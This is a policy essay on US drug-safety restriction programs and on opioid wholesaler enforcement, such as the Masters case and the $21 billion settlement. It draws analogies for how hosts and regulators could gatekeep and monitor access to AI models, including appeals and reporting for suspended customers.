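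Training didn't reliably teach doctors the most important rule. In the 2016 report, 23% of surveyed prescribers, all of them enrolled in the program, wrongly answered that patients could keep taking the drugs after stopping their daily opioids. Some manufacturers also undermined the program's safety rules. In 2019 a federal jury convicted executives of the company that made Subsys, one of the drugs in the program, of bribing practitioners to prescribe it for unapproved uses. The FDA had found no violations of the program by September 2019, and it told the Inspector General that a program can miss its goals through no fault of the manufacturer. This program's design was partly to blame, because it checked doctors and pharmacies but not whether each patient was taking opioids daily, which determined how dangerous the drugs were.

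### Isotretinoin pregnancies

iPLEDGE, which blocks dispensing without a recent negative pregnancy test, should show how well such checks work in good conditions.

The best comparison for iPLEDGE is with SMART, the less strict program it replaced. A study at Kaiser Permanente in California, which spanned the switch, found 29 pregnancies exposed to isotretinoin in 9,912 courses of treatment between March 2004 and February 2008. Reviews disagree about whether iPLEDGE worked better than SMART. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* reports that the risk fell significantly under iPLEDGE, while *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* concludes from comparative data that iPLEDGE didn't significantly reduce fetal exposure.

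With only 29 pregnancies, the study couldn't have detected a moderate improvement. If each program had covered half the treatment courses, pregnancies would have had to fall from about 21 to 8, or roughly 60%, for the difference to be statistically significant. A program that prevented a quarter of these pregnancies would be well worth having, but the study would probably not have detected its effect.

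Pregnancies continued, with over 4,600 reported in the US between 2006 and 2017, according to *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme*. The rate was highest in iPLEDGE's first year, at 0.65%, and then settled between 0.3% and 0.5%. The early drop might mean that the program improved with practice, but it might also mean that patients and doctors reported a smaller share of pregnancies.

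*Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age*, a German study, gives rates of 3.3 to 6.5 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 users in the US, 3.1 to 6.2 in Canada, 3.5 to 6.7 in Germany and 0.32 to 0.95 in France. Canada is the most interesting comparison because its program is voluntary. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* describes it as requiring written consent, two negative tests before treatment and two reliable forms of contraception. If a voluntary program does as well as iPLEDGE, the US program, then iPLEDGE's monthly checks may add very little.

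The comparison is too rough to settle this. The American figures come from reports to the FDA, which miss many pregnancies, while the Canadian ones come from health-system records. The American figures also start in 1997, years before iPLEDGE began. A better study would count pregnancies the same way in both countries over the same years.

A monthly check can stop a woman who is already pregnant from getting more capsules, but preventing pregnancy after a woman collects them depends on contraception. According to *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy*, prescription data showed a small rise in contraceptive use alongside isotretinoin immediately after iPLEDGE began, but no lasting change.

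None of these studies compares iPLEDGE with having no program. They suggest that the extra strictness added less than its designers hoped, but they don't show that the FDA could safely drop pregnancy tests.

### The rise and end of the clozapine program

Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that hasn't responded to other treatment. It causes agranulocytosis, a severe loss of infection-fighting white blood cells, in about 1.3% of patients within a year. Eight patients in Finland died of it soon after the drug's launch there in the 1970s. To get US approval in 1989, the manufacturer set up a system of weekly blood tests. In 2015 the FDA approved a single REMS for all manufacturers. Doctors and pharmacies had to be certified, every patient had to be registered, and pharmacists had to check the patient's blood count before dispensing the drug. Patients had blood tests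 weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and then monthly for as long as they took the drug.

A delay does more harm with clozapine than with isotretinoin. Someone with acne can usually wait a week for capsules, but a patient who stops clozapine may relapse into psychosis and be hospitalized.

On November 15, 2021, the manufacturers moved the clozapine program to a new contractor and computer system, and every doctor and pharmacy had to certify again. *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing* (Sarpatwari, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a flood of calls and long waits. To keep patients safe, the FDA announced that month that it wouldn't object if pharmacists dispensed clozapine without the program's authorisation, or if wholesalers shipped it to pharmacies without confirming that they had enrolled.

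The FDA announced a full re-evaluation in September 2023. The FDA (2025) reports that it reviewed published research and side-effect reports and ran studies with Brigham and Women's Hospital, the Department of Veterans Affairs and its Sentinel monitoring system, which together covered 20 years of data. It found that the risk was highest in the first several months and never reached zero, so patients still needed blood tests. But it also found that doctors understood the risk much better than in 1989, and that medical training and health systems now routinely covered it.

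In November 2024, two FDA advisory committees reviewed the evidence. According to Psychiatric News (2025), they voted 14 to 1 in favor of eliminating key parts of the program, after prescribers and patient groups testified that it sometimes caused life-threatening interruptions in treatment. *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia* reports testimony about hospital stays and suicide attempts. People who testify at a hearing tend to have had bad experiences, so the testimony shows that serious harm happened but not how often.

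Sarpatwari and Lu's team had surveyed a broader group of 196 doctors who prescribed clozapine. About two-thirds thought the benefits of certification outweighed the drawbacks, and slightly more thought so about the blood-test requirement. But 60% agreed the blood-test requirement often delayed treatment. Only 30% of the doctors contacted responded, and the survey left out any doctor who had avoided clozapine altogether because of the program.

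The FDA stopped expecting participation in the program on February 24, 2025, and formally ended it on June 13. Doctors should still order blood tests on the same schedule, and the label keeps its most serious warning, but pharmacists no longer have to withhold the drug when a result is missing.

*Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compared prescribing before and after the program ended, using the health records of 201,335 adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder. The average rate of new clozapine prescriptions rose from 9.86 to 14.99 per 10,000 person-months (one person-month is one patient followed for one month). The increase was gradual, and the rate reached 26.45 by April 2026. About 7% of patients were taking the drug in an average month after the program ended, compared with 6% before.

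The rate rose even though the number of new patients per month fell from 154 to 140. This happened because the number of people in the database who could have started clozapine fell much faster, by about 40% based on Preusch and colleagues' averages. If the people who dropped out of the records mostly had milder illness, the rate would have risen even if doctors hadn't changed their behaviour. The study also had no comparison group of patients outside the US.

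Preusch and colleagues measured prescribing, not harm, so they can't show whether more patients have developed agranulocytosis, a severe loss of white blood cells, since the program ended. To reliably detect a rise in agranulocytosis from 1.3% to 2%, researchers would need roughly 5,000 new patients from before the program ended and 5,000 from after. At 140 new patients a month, this database would take about three years to supply the second group.

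*Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* cites a large study in which patients who had taken the drug for a year were at no greater risk with tests every three months than with monthly tests. The study supports less frequent testing later in treatment, but the risk is highest in the early months, and the FDA now relies on doctors to order tests during that period without a system that stops them if they forget.

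### What registries add

A registry's main use is to show how common a harm is, though it doesn't prevent harm directly. Side-effect reports can't show this because they give the number of people harmed but not the number treated. One doctor in the 2023 interviews valued the compulsory data collection on natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis and Crohn's disease, for this reason. In the fentanyl program, the FDA spent years asking manufacturers for facts about patients that a registry would have recorded from the start.

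Programs usually combine a registry with training and checks, so studies can't easily isolate the registry's effect on safety. The evidence on patients' reactions is clearer. For *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* (2022), Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues interviewed 63 patients and caregivers about four restricted drugs, and 36 (57%) worried about sharing their data with the manufacturer. The enrolment form for vigabatrin, an epilepsy drug, let doctors and insurers disclose patients' personal and medical information to the company for purposes including discussing their insurance coverage. Some patients suspected that their data would be used for marketing. Many thought it unfair that they had to hand over personal information to get a prescription.

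A quarter of the participants liked that their data might help other patients. Others had false hopes, such as the patient who thought the manufacturer would compensate her if the drug harmed her. Patients mostly wanted companies to collect only what the safety program needed, remove names and delete the data after a limited time. People would probably worry even more about AI usage logs, and all three rules would be sensible for a provider that monitors prompts.

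### Delays and refusals

In the same interviews, 34 participants (54%) described trouble getting their drug for reasons other than insurance. Some patients on natalizumab had to travel because their nearest infusion centre hadn't enrolled. A patient taking riociguat, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, needed almost a month to get all the forms signed and find a certified pharmacy. People taking sodium oxybate for narcolepsy had to have an adult at home to sign for each delivery, although one patient preferred home delivery to dealing with a local pharmacy.

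Many participants also found the programs comforting. One had decided to take natalizumab because the risk was low and doctors were monitoring it closely. Over a third of the participants came from Craigslist and another third from patient groups, so the study's percentages may not apply to patients in general. All of them had taken the drug, so the study leaves out anyone who gave up during enrolment or whose doctor never offered it.

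In interviews, one gastroenterologist thought that an ordinary colleague would send patients to a university hospital to avoid enrolling. A sleep specialist had noticed that the effort put some colleagues off prescribing sodium oxybate, and thought this might be a good thing. It could be, if the doctors put off are the inexperienced ones, but a patient who lives four hours from a university hospital may end up without treatment.

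Restricted drug programs take up staff time at hospitals and pharmacies. In testimony for NCHR, a health research group, a former hospital pharmacist described orders for restricted drugs that took an hour or more to process. She could have over 300 orders to check in an eight-hour shift, an average of less than two minutes each. She thought busy staff might not always have followed the rules, so a program that takes too long may be less safe than intended.

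Companies that write access rules for AI should expect the same effects. A large bank can assign someone to handle Anthropic's applications and audits. A small hospital may use a weaker model instead, and the provider would record that as one fewer risky customer rather than as a burden of its rules.

### Blocking generic rivals

Generic companies can normally buy samples for testing from a wholesaler. Under restricted distribution, wholesalers may sell only to enrolled pharmacies and clinics, so a generic company has to ask the original manufacturer.

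Generic companies complained for years that manufacturers used safety programs as an excuse not to sell them samples. In *Don't sell out safety*, Worthy (2016) argues that the generic companies exaggerated. In her view, a law forcing manufacturers to sell samples could let dangerous drugs reach people who didn't follow the safety rules. She points out that the FDA had already offered to write letters confirming that a sale wouldn't break a program's rules, and that nearly a dozen drugs with these programs had generic versions.

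Worthy's safety concern is fair, but the rest of her argument is weaker. The existence of some generics doesn't show that manufacturers never delayed others. An FDA letter also removes the manufacturer's excuse for refusing to sell, but doesn't require it to sell. Worthy herself describes how Turing Pharmaceuticals put pyrimethamine, an old drug with no REMS, under restricted distribution and raised its price by 5,000%. She treats this as an outlier because no safety program was involved, but it shows how valuable control over distribution can be, which gives manufacturers a motive for delay.

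Congress settled the argument in December 2019 with the CREATES Act. A generic developer that can't buy enough samples on reasonable commercial terms can sue, and a court can order the manufacturer to sell them and to pay the developer's legal costs plus a further sum as a deterrent. If the drug has safe-use elements, the developer first needs the FDA's authorisation. This addresses Worthy's main concern, because the FDA decides whether the developer can handle the drug safely, and the manufacturer can't use safety as a reason to refuse a rival.

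A similar law for restricted AI models could let a public body judge whether an outside tester or competing developer is safe, and require the provider to sell to any it approved on normal terms.

### Drugs that reached patients because of restrictions

The main defence of these programs is that without them, patients would often have no drug at all. Worthy argues that many patients with cancer, multiple sclerosis, epilepsy and other serious diseases depend on drugs that might never have been available without restrictions. The FDA's decisions to impose safe-use elements support this argument, but they show only what the FDA believed at the time, which could have been wrong.

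Natalizumab provides better evidence. It left the market because it can cause progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, an often fatal brain infection, and it returned with a safety program. Similarly, several countries withdrew clozapine after the Finnish deaths, and Americans got it only once the manufacturer had set up compulsory blood tests. In both cases patients went without the drug until the restrictions were in place.

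This evidence supports restricted release over a ban. It doesn't show that every part of a program is necessary, or that a part needed at the start is still needed. A program can also reduce a use that turns out to be good. Sarpatwari and colleagues' 2023 article cites a study in which unapproved use of eltrombopag, a drug for a bleeding disorder, fell while a program covered the drug. The FDA later approved that use.

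The clozapine restrictions lasted 36 years, although the FDA eventually concluded that doctors had long since learned what the restrictions were meant to teach. The FDA can already end a program that is no longer needed, but it has to find the time and data to check whether that is the case. Rules for AI models will go out of date much faster, so a better default would be for each restriction to expire on a fixed date unless the company or regulator that imposed it can show that it still prevents harm.

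## Enforcement against drug wholesalers and pharmacies

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) directly regulates wholesalers and pharmacies that handle opioids. These companies don't prescribe the drugs or abuse them, so lawmakers need a good reason to hold them responsible for people who do.

### When to hold an intermediary responsible

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, gave the best-known account. He defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoers. An accountant who could refuse to sign false accounts is one example. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's four conditions for imposing it. In plainer words, they are:

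- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoers.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the costs to innocent third parties, such as honest customers who face delays and refusals.

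Opioid wholesalers seem to fit the conditions well. Police struggle to find everyone who buys pills from a corrupt pharmacy. The wholesaler earns money from that pharmacy's orders, so it has little reason to refuse them. Only registered wholesalers may supply opioids, and they already record every order.

The argument for gatekeeper liability depends on cost. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, explains that governments use gatekeepers because police budgets are limited, some wrongdoers can't pay a fine, and a company close to the misconduct may notice it earlier. But *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, a 2017 article on corporate wrongdoing, argues that such rules are justified only if adding them deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, which is very hard to prove.

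### Penalties for a sponsor

When a company breaks the rules of a REMS, the government takes action against the sponsor. In 2010 the FDA approved Novo Nordisk's diabetes drug Victoza with a REMS that required the company to tell doctors the drug might cause a rare thyroid cancer. A 2011 survey found that half of the primary care doctors surveyed didn't know about the risk, so the FDA required changes to the program.

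The Justice Department's *Novo Nordisk Agrees to Pay $58 Million for Failure to Comply* alleges that the company then told its sales force to give doctors statements that obscured the warning, and that some sales representatives gave the impression that the warning was wrong or unimportant. In September 2017 Novo Nordisk agreed to pay $58.65 million, of which $12.15 million was forfeited profits and $46.5 million was to settle claims that its conduct had led public health programs to pay for prescriptions they shouldn't have covered.

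*REMS Program Violations Result in Disgorgement and False Claims Act Liability* (Walsh, 2017) says the Victoza settlement should interest every company with a REMS drug. But the payment came about seven years after the alleged conduct began, and Victoza's sales exceeded $2 billion in 2014 alone. Whistleblowers had filed seven of the lawsuits that the settlement resolved, and the law entitles them to a share of the money. This incentive is useful because a survey can show that doctors don't know about a risk, but not what sales staff told them.

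Penalties on the sponsor work best against the sponsor's own misconduct. They are weaker when the failure happens downstream. In the fast-acting fentanyl program, for example, many patients who were not opioid-tolerant got the drug, and the FDA found no violations of the program.

### One order in a wholesaler's system

Under the Controlled Substances Act, a wholesaler registered to sell opioids must run a system that identifies suspicious orders. Under DEA rules, these include orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern. The wholesaler must report them to the DEA, then either refuse the order, or investigate it and ship it only if the drugs aren't likely to end up on the illegal market.

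The D.C. Circuit's *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017) describes one such system in detail. Masters supplied pharmacies across the United States. In 2008 the DEA accused it of filling suspicious orders from rogue internet pharmacies without reporting them. Masters settled in 2009 for $500,000 and promised to build a better system.

Suppose a pharmacy's monthly orders of oxycodone, a strong opioid, ranged from 7,000 to 10,000 tablets over the previous six months. Masters' software would set the pharmacy's limit at its highest month, 10,000. If the pharmacy had bought 9,000 tablets in the past 30 days and ordered another 2,000, the software would hold the new order. It would also hold orders placed more often than before or at unusual times.

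An employee then had to call the pharmacy, ask for an explanation, record it and verify it independently. The pharmacy had to supply a list of everything it had dispensed in the most recent month. The employee also checked the pharmacy's file, including notes from any visits. Warning signs included a long queue at an odd time of day, or several cars with out-of-state number plates in the car park. If everything was consistent with an honest business, Masters could ship the order. Otherwise, its own protocol required it to report the order and refuse to fill it.

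This software compared each pharmacy with its own past orders, so a pharmacy that had always sold to drug dealers would look normal. Once staff released an oversized order, the higher total could also raise the pharmacy's limit for the following months.

Some pharmacies that bought from Masters showed stronger warning signs. At one, customers paid cash for 85% of controlled-drug prescriptions. Another told Masters that controlled drugs made up 30% of its prescriptions, but its own records showed about 70%. A third paid Masters $39 for oxycodone that insurers reimbursed at $32, so it was unclear how it could be making a profit.

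### How Masters ignored its own warnings

Masters' software worked, but on hundreds of occasions its staff neither reported a held order nor did the checks needed to clear it. They deleted some orders and reduced others to sizes that no longer triggered a hold. They released many more with no record that anyone had called the pharmacy.

When staff did ask questions, they accepted poor answers. One pharmacy explained its large orders by saying it served two small nursing homes, but nobody recorded the homes' names or how many residents they had. Another said it was in a building with 60 doctors, and nobody checked whether those doctors would prescribe strong opioids. Employees frequently noted that they were filling an order "with reservation", then shipped it without telling the DEA.

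The DEA began new proceedings in 2013 and alleged that Masters had shipped millions of doses to eight illegitimate pharmacies in Florida and Nevada. The administrative judge thought Masters had to report an order only if staff had found that the pharmacy was probably diverting drugs. On that reading, she found only one failure. The DEA's acting head overruled her and revoked Masters' registration, because a suspicion requires much less evidence than a probability. The D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation in June 2017.

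The court treated a held order as suspicious until the wholesaler cleared it. The wholesaler could either report the order and refuse to ship it, or investigate and resolve the doubts before making the sale. This gives the company a fair choice and makes the party that profits from the order responsible for investigating it.

Deleting or trimming orders probably kept some oxycodone away from bad pharmacies, but it also hid the attempted purchases from the DEA, whose investigators combine reports from the whole supply chain. An AI company that blocks a suspicious customer without telling anyone creates the same problem.

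The DEA could also establish the violation from Masters' own files, without proving that any particular tablet had reached a drug dealer. That is much easier than tracing harm back through several companies.

The court held that the three warning signs in the regulation were only examples, which made it harder to know exactly what to report. *DEA Administrative Decisions* (Hull, 2018) notes that after the ruling, the industry was still complaining that the DEA hadn't clarified its rules. The complaint was reasonable, but it doesn't excuse a company that ignores warnings from its own software.

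### From small fines to $21 billion

| Year | Company | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | McKesson, a national wholesaler | Paid $13.25 million over unreported suspicious orders |
| 2008 | Cardinal Health, a national wholesaler | Paid $34 million over similar claims |
| 2015 | Masters | Lost its registration |
| 2017 | McKesson | Paid $150 million and had to suspend sales of controlled drugs from several warehouses |
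| 2019 | Rochester Drug Cooperative, a regional wholesaler | Faced criminal charges and paid $20 million |
| 2022 | McKesson, Cardinal and AmerisourceBergen | Finalised a settlement of up to $21 billion |
| 2025 | Walgreens, a pharmacy chain | Agreed to pay up to $350 million |

The early fines did little to change wholesalers' behavior. McKesson had annual revenue of about $100 billion when it paid $13.25 million and promised to monitor orders better. When the company settled again in 2017, the Justice Department said McKesson's Colorado warehouse had processed over 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs from 2008 to 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious.

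The Rochester Drug Cooperative case was the first in which federal prosecutors charged a drug wholesaler and its executives with drug trafficking. Prosecutors said the company filled over 1.5 million orders for controlled drugs from 2012 to 2016 and reported four as suspicious. The company admitted wrongdoing in a deal that deferred prosecution. A jury convicted its former chief executive, Laurence Doud, in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 27 months in prison. Shareholders pay a company's fine, so the threat of prison probably influences executives more.

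Thousands of state and local governments also sued the wholesalers. The three largest agreed to pay up to $21 billion, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and to change how they monitor orders. Their sales staff may no longer influence decisions about suspicious orders. The three companies must also fund an independent clearinghouse that combines their data.

A pharmacy might buy 8,000 tablets a month from each of three wholesalers, and each would see a customer of ordinary size, while the clearinghouse's combined records would show 24,000. The clearinghouse's main limit is that it misses purchases from smaller wholesalers that don't take part. The SUPPORT Act of 2018 partly addresses this by requiring the DEA to let wholesalers see how many suppliers a pharmacy has and the total amount of opioids they ship to it.

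Pharmacies have their own duty not to knowingly fill a prescription that has no legitimate medical purpose. The Justice Department sued CVS in December 2024 and Walgreens a month later, alleging that the two largest chains had filled unlawful prescriptions despite clear warning signs and had pressured their pharmacists to work fast. Walgreens settled in April 2025 without admitting liability, and CVS denied the allegations. A pharmacist can see the patient, the doctor's name and the dose, whereas a wholesaler usually sees only the total order.

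### The Huntington case

Cabell County, West Virginia, and its largest city, Huntington, sued the three wholesalers in 2017 and stayed out of the national settlement in the hope of recovering more. They claimed that the companies delivered over 127 million painkillers to the county's pharmacies from 2006 to 2014 (Bloomberg, 2025), or nearly 150 a year for each of about 96,000 residents. According to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Distributors Must Face $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling* (2025), $2.5 billion was at stake.

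Judge David Faber ruled for the wholesalers in 2022. He held that the state's public nuisance law, which covers unreasonable interference with rights the public shares, didn't apply to sales of prescription drugs. He also found that the companies had met their duty to report. A federal appeals court rejected both conclusions in October 2025. According to Carrier Management (2025), the court found that the companies had repeatedly shipped orders above their own thresholds without telling the DEA. AmerisourceBergen alone had filled 775 potentially suspicious orders from one pharmacy over five years.

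The appeals court sent the case back to Faber, who ruled for the wholesalers again in November 2026. *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Faber found doctors, acting mostly in good faith, had prescribed more opioids because medical opinion on treating pain had changed. Pharmacists ordered enough to fill those prescriptions, and the wholesalers saw only the bulk orders. Faber did not find it unreasonable for the wholesalers to fill those orders. The county and city plan to appeal.

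Faber's argument about causation is strong. If ordinary doctors prescribed most of the tablets, a wholesaler could have reported every unusual order and still shipped most of them. A gatekeeper that looks for unusual behaviour can't catch a harmful practice that has become normal. But the argument is a weaker excuse for the unreported orders, because a report might have helped the DEA find the pharmacies that weren't acting in good faith.

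The case also shows how slow and uncertain lawsuits over harm can be. After nine years, the county and city have recovered nothing from these companies. The DEA needed only the evidence in Masters' files to close down the company's opioid business, though this still took seven years from the first accusation to the revocation.

### What enforcement achieved, and for whom

US pharmacies dispensed about 255 million opioid prescriptions in 2012 and 142 million in 2020, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Enforcement probably contributed to the decline, but so did new medical guidelines, state prescription databases and limits set by insurers. Their effects are hard to separate because they all arrived at about the same time.

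The evidence from Florida is better. In 2010 and 2011 the state cracked down on clinics that sold opioids to almost anyone, restricted dispensing by doctors and joined federal agents in raids. The CDC found that the state's death rate from oxycodone overdoses fell by 52% from 2010 to 2012. The drop came from a combination of measures, so it can't be credited to wholesaler enforcement alone.

Nationally, deaths from all opioids rose from about 23,000 in 2012 to about 69,000 in 2020, mostly because of illegally made fentanyl. Some people who lost access to pills switched to more dangerous drugs. The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Liccardo Pacula found that after OxyContin was redesigned in 2010 to make the tablets harder to crush, heroin deaths rose most in the states where people had misused OxyContin most. Earlier enforcement might have prevented many people from becoming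 addicted, but by the time the large penalties came, cutting the supply of pills was a much less effective way to save lives.

Enforcement also hurt patients who had done nothing wrong. In March 2023 the New York Times reported that the limits under the national settlement were making it harder to get painkillers and drugs for anxiety and attention disorders. Pharmacists often didn't know their limits until a wholesaler cut off an order. Buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction, is itself a controlled drug, so a pharmacy that takes on many new addiction patients can look suspicious.

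Wholesalers err towards refusing orders because shipping too much may cost them billions, while wrongly refusing an order loses them a small sale. Huang notes that gatekeeping can burden customers and third parties. A regulator that counts only the bad orders a company let through will miss these burdens.

### Would AI intermediaries make good gatekeepers?

Lawmakers could give similar duties to cloud resellers, sites that host models and platforms that carry other companies' apps. Serious misuse meets Kraakman's first condition fairly easily, because an attacker may be anonymous or in a country that won't prosecute. Whether the other conditions are met depends on the type of intermediary.

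| Intermediary | Its own reasons to prevent misuse | Can it stop misuse? | Can it detect misuse at reasonable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud reseller that runs the model | Reputation and its contract with the provider, but it earns money from use | Yes, on its own servers | Yes, if it keeps records, though reviewing them intrudes on customers |
| Site that offers weights for download | Mostly reputation | Only by removing the file before people copy it | No, because it can't see how people use the model |
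| Gateway that relays requests from apps | Some, since a provider could cut it off | It can block an app, which may then connect to the provider directly | Yes, if it keeps the requests |
| App store | Reputation, but it may earn a share of sales | It can remove an app | Only through app reviews and complaints |

A cloud reseller is the best candidate for a legal duty to review flagged traffic. Amazon already does this for Claude Fable under its arrangement with Anthropic, but a legal duty would also bind a reseller whose provider demanded less. The duty wouldn't reliably stop misuse, because someone Amazon blocks can go elsewhere. It therefore makes the most sense for abilities that people can't yet get from a downloadable model, and it should apply to every host of models with those abilities.

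A download site is poorly placed to monitor how people use the models it hosts. It could reasonably have a duty to remove a model that a regulator has found dangerous, but making it liable for everything people later do with the model would mainly discourage it from hosting models at all.

One precedent outside medicine is the US Federal Trade Commission's 2019 requirement that Facebook supervise the developers whose apps used its data. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) studies rules like this, which require a large firm to write inspection rights into its contracts and to pressure or punish business partners that break the rules. This helps a regulator with few staff, but Van Loo warns that poorly designed rules would give the firm broad, unaccountable power. For example, a cloud company that also sells its own AI models would have an obvious reason to be strict with rivals.

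### A suspicious order of model use

A drug order lists the buyer, the drug, the quantity and the date. Copying the DEA's definition of a suspicious order would work badly for AI because quantity is a much weaker sign of misuse. A company that launches a successful product may send 100 times as many requests as it did the week before, while an attacker may need only 50.

A mismatch between a customer's declared business and its actual use would be more informative, as it was with the pharmacy whose records contradicted its claim about controlled drugs. Suppose a medical software company sends 200,000 requests a week, and a classifier for hacking normally flags 200 of them. If it flags 8,000 one week, a thief may have stolen the company's login credentials, or the company may have hired a security team. The host could detect the change from the classifier's counts without anyone reading a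 patient's chart.

Other reasonable triggers include:

- hundreds of slight variations on a request that the filter has just blocked
- several new accounts that share a payment card and ask closely related questions
- a customer whose requests systematically cover a model's abilities, as someone copying the model might do

The trigger for reporting should be an account's pattern of use, not each flagged request. Most individual flags are false alarms, and reporting all of them would bury the useful ones. Banking shows the risk of over-reporting. Huang mentions that HSBC paid $85 million over inadequate monitoring. Penalties like that give banks a strong reason to report anything doubtful, and US financial firms now file over four million suspicious-activity reports a year.

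Once an account met a trigger, the host could have the same choice as a drug wholesaler. It could suspend the risky use and report it, or investigate, keep a record of the evidence and restore access. A regulator could inspect a sample of those records each year. If they showed that staff had reopened many accounts "with reservation", the regulator could act before anyone proved that an attack had succeeded.

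Inspecting AI hosts would matter more than fining them heavily after a disaster. Huang's model predicts that companies with a duty to block wrongdoers will try less hard when police catch fewer wrongdoers, even if those caught are punished more harshly, because the companies' own failures are less likely to be discovered. AI misuse is often hard to trace, so hosts would have little to fear from lawsuits alone.

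The DEA receives wholesalers' reports, but no US agency has that role for AI misuse, so hosts could begin by reporting to the model's provider. A clearinghouse could combine reports from several hosts to find a misuser who spreads requests among them. It would need stricter privacy rules than the wholesalers' reporting system, because pharmacies are licensed businesses, while many AI users are private individuals. It could limit the damage from mistakes by sharing account-level alerts and identifying a person only after two hosts had confirmed serious misuse.

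To avoid over-correcting as the wholesalers did, hosts should tell suspended customers the general reason, let them appeal to a person, and answer within a few days. They should also have to publish how many suspensions they reversed. If a hospital loses its chart summariser because its security team tested the wrong system, doctors can go back to reading charts for a day or two, but they shouldn't have to for a month.
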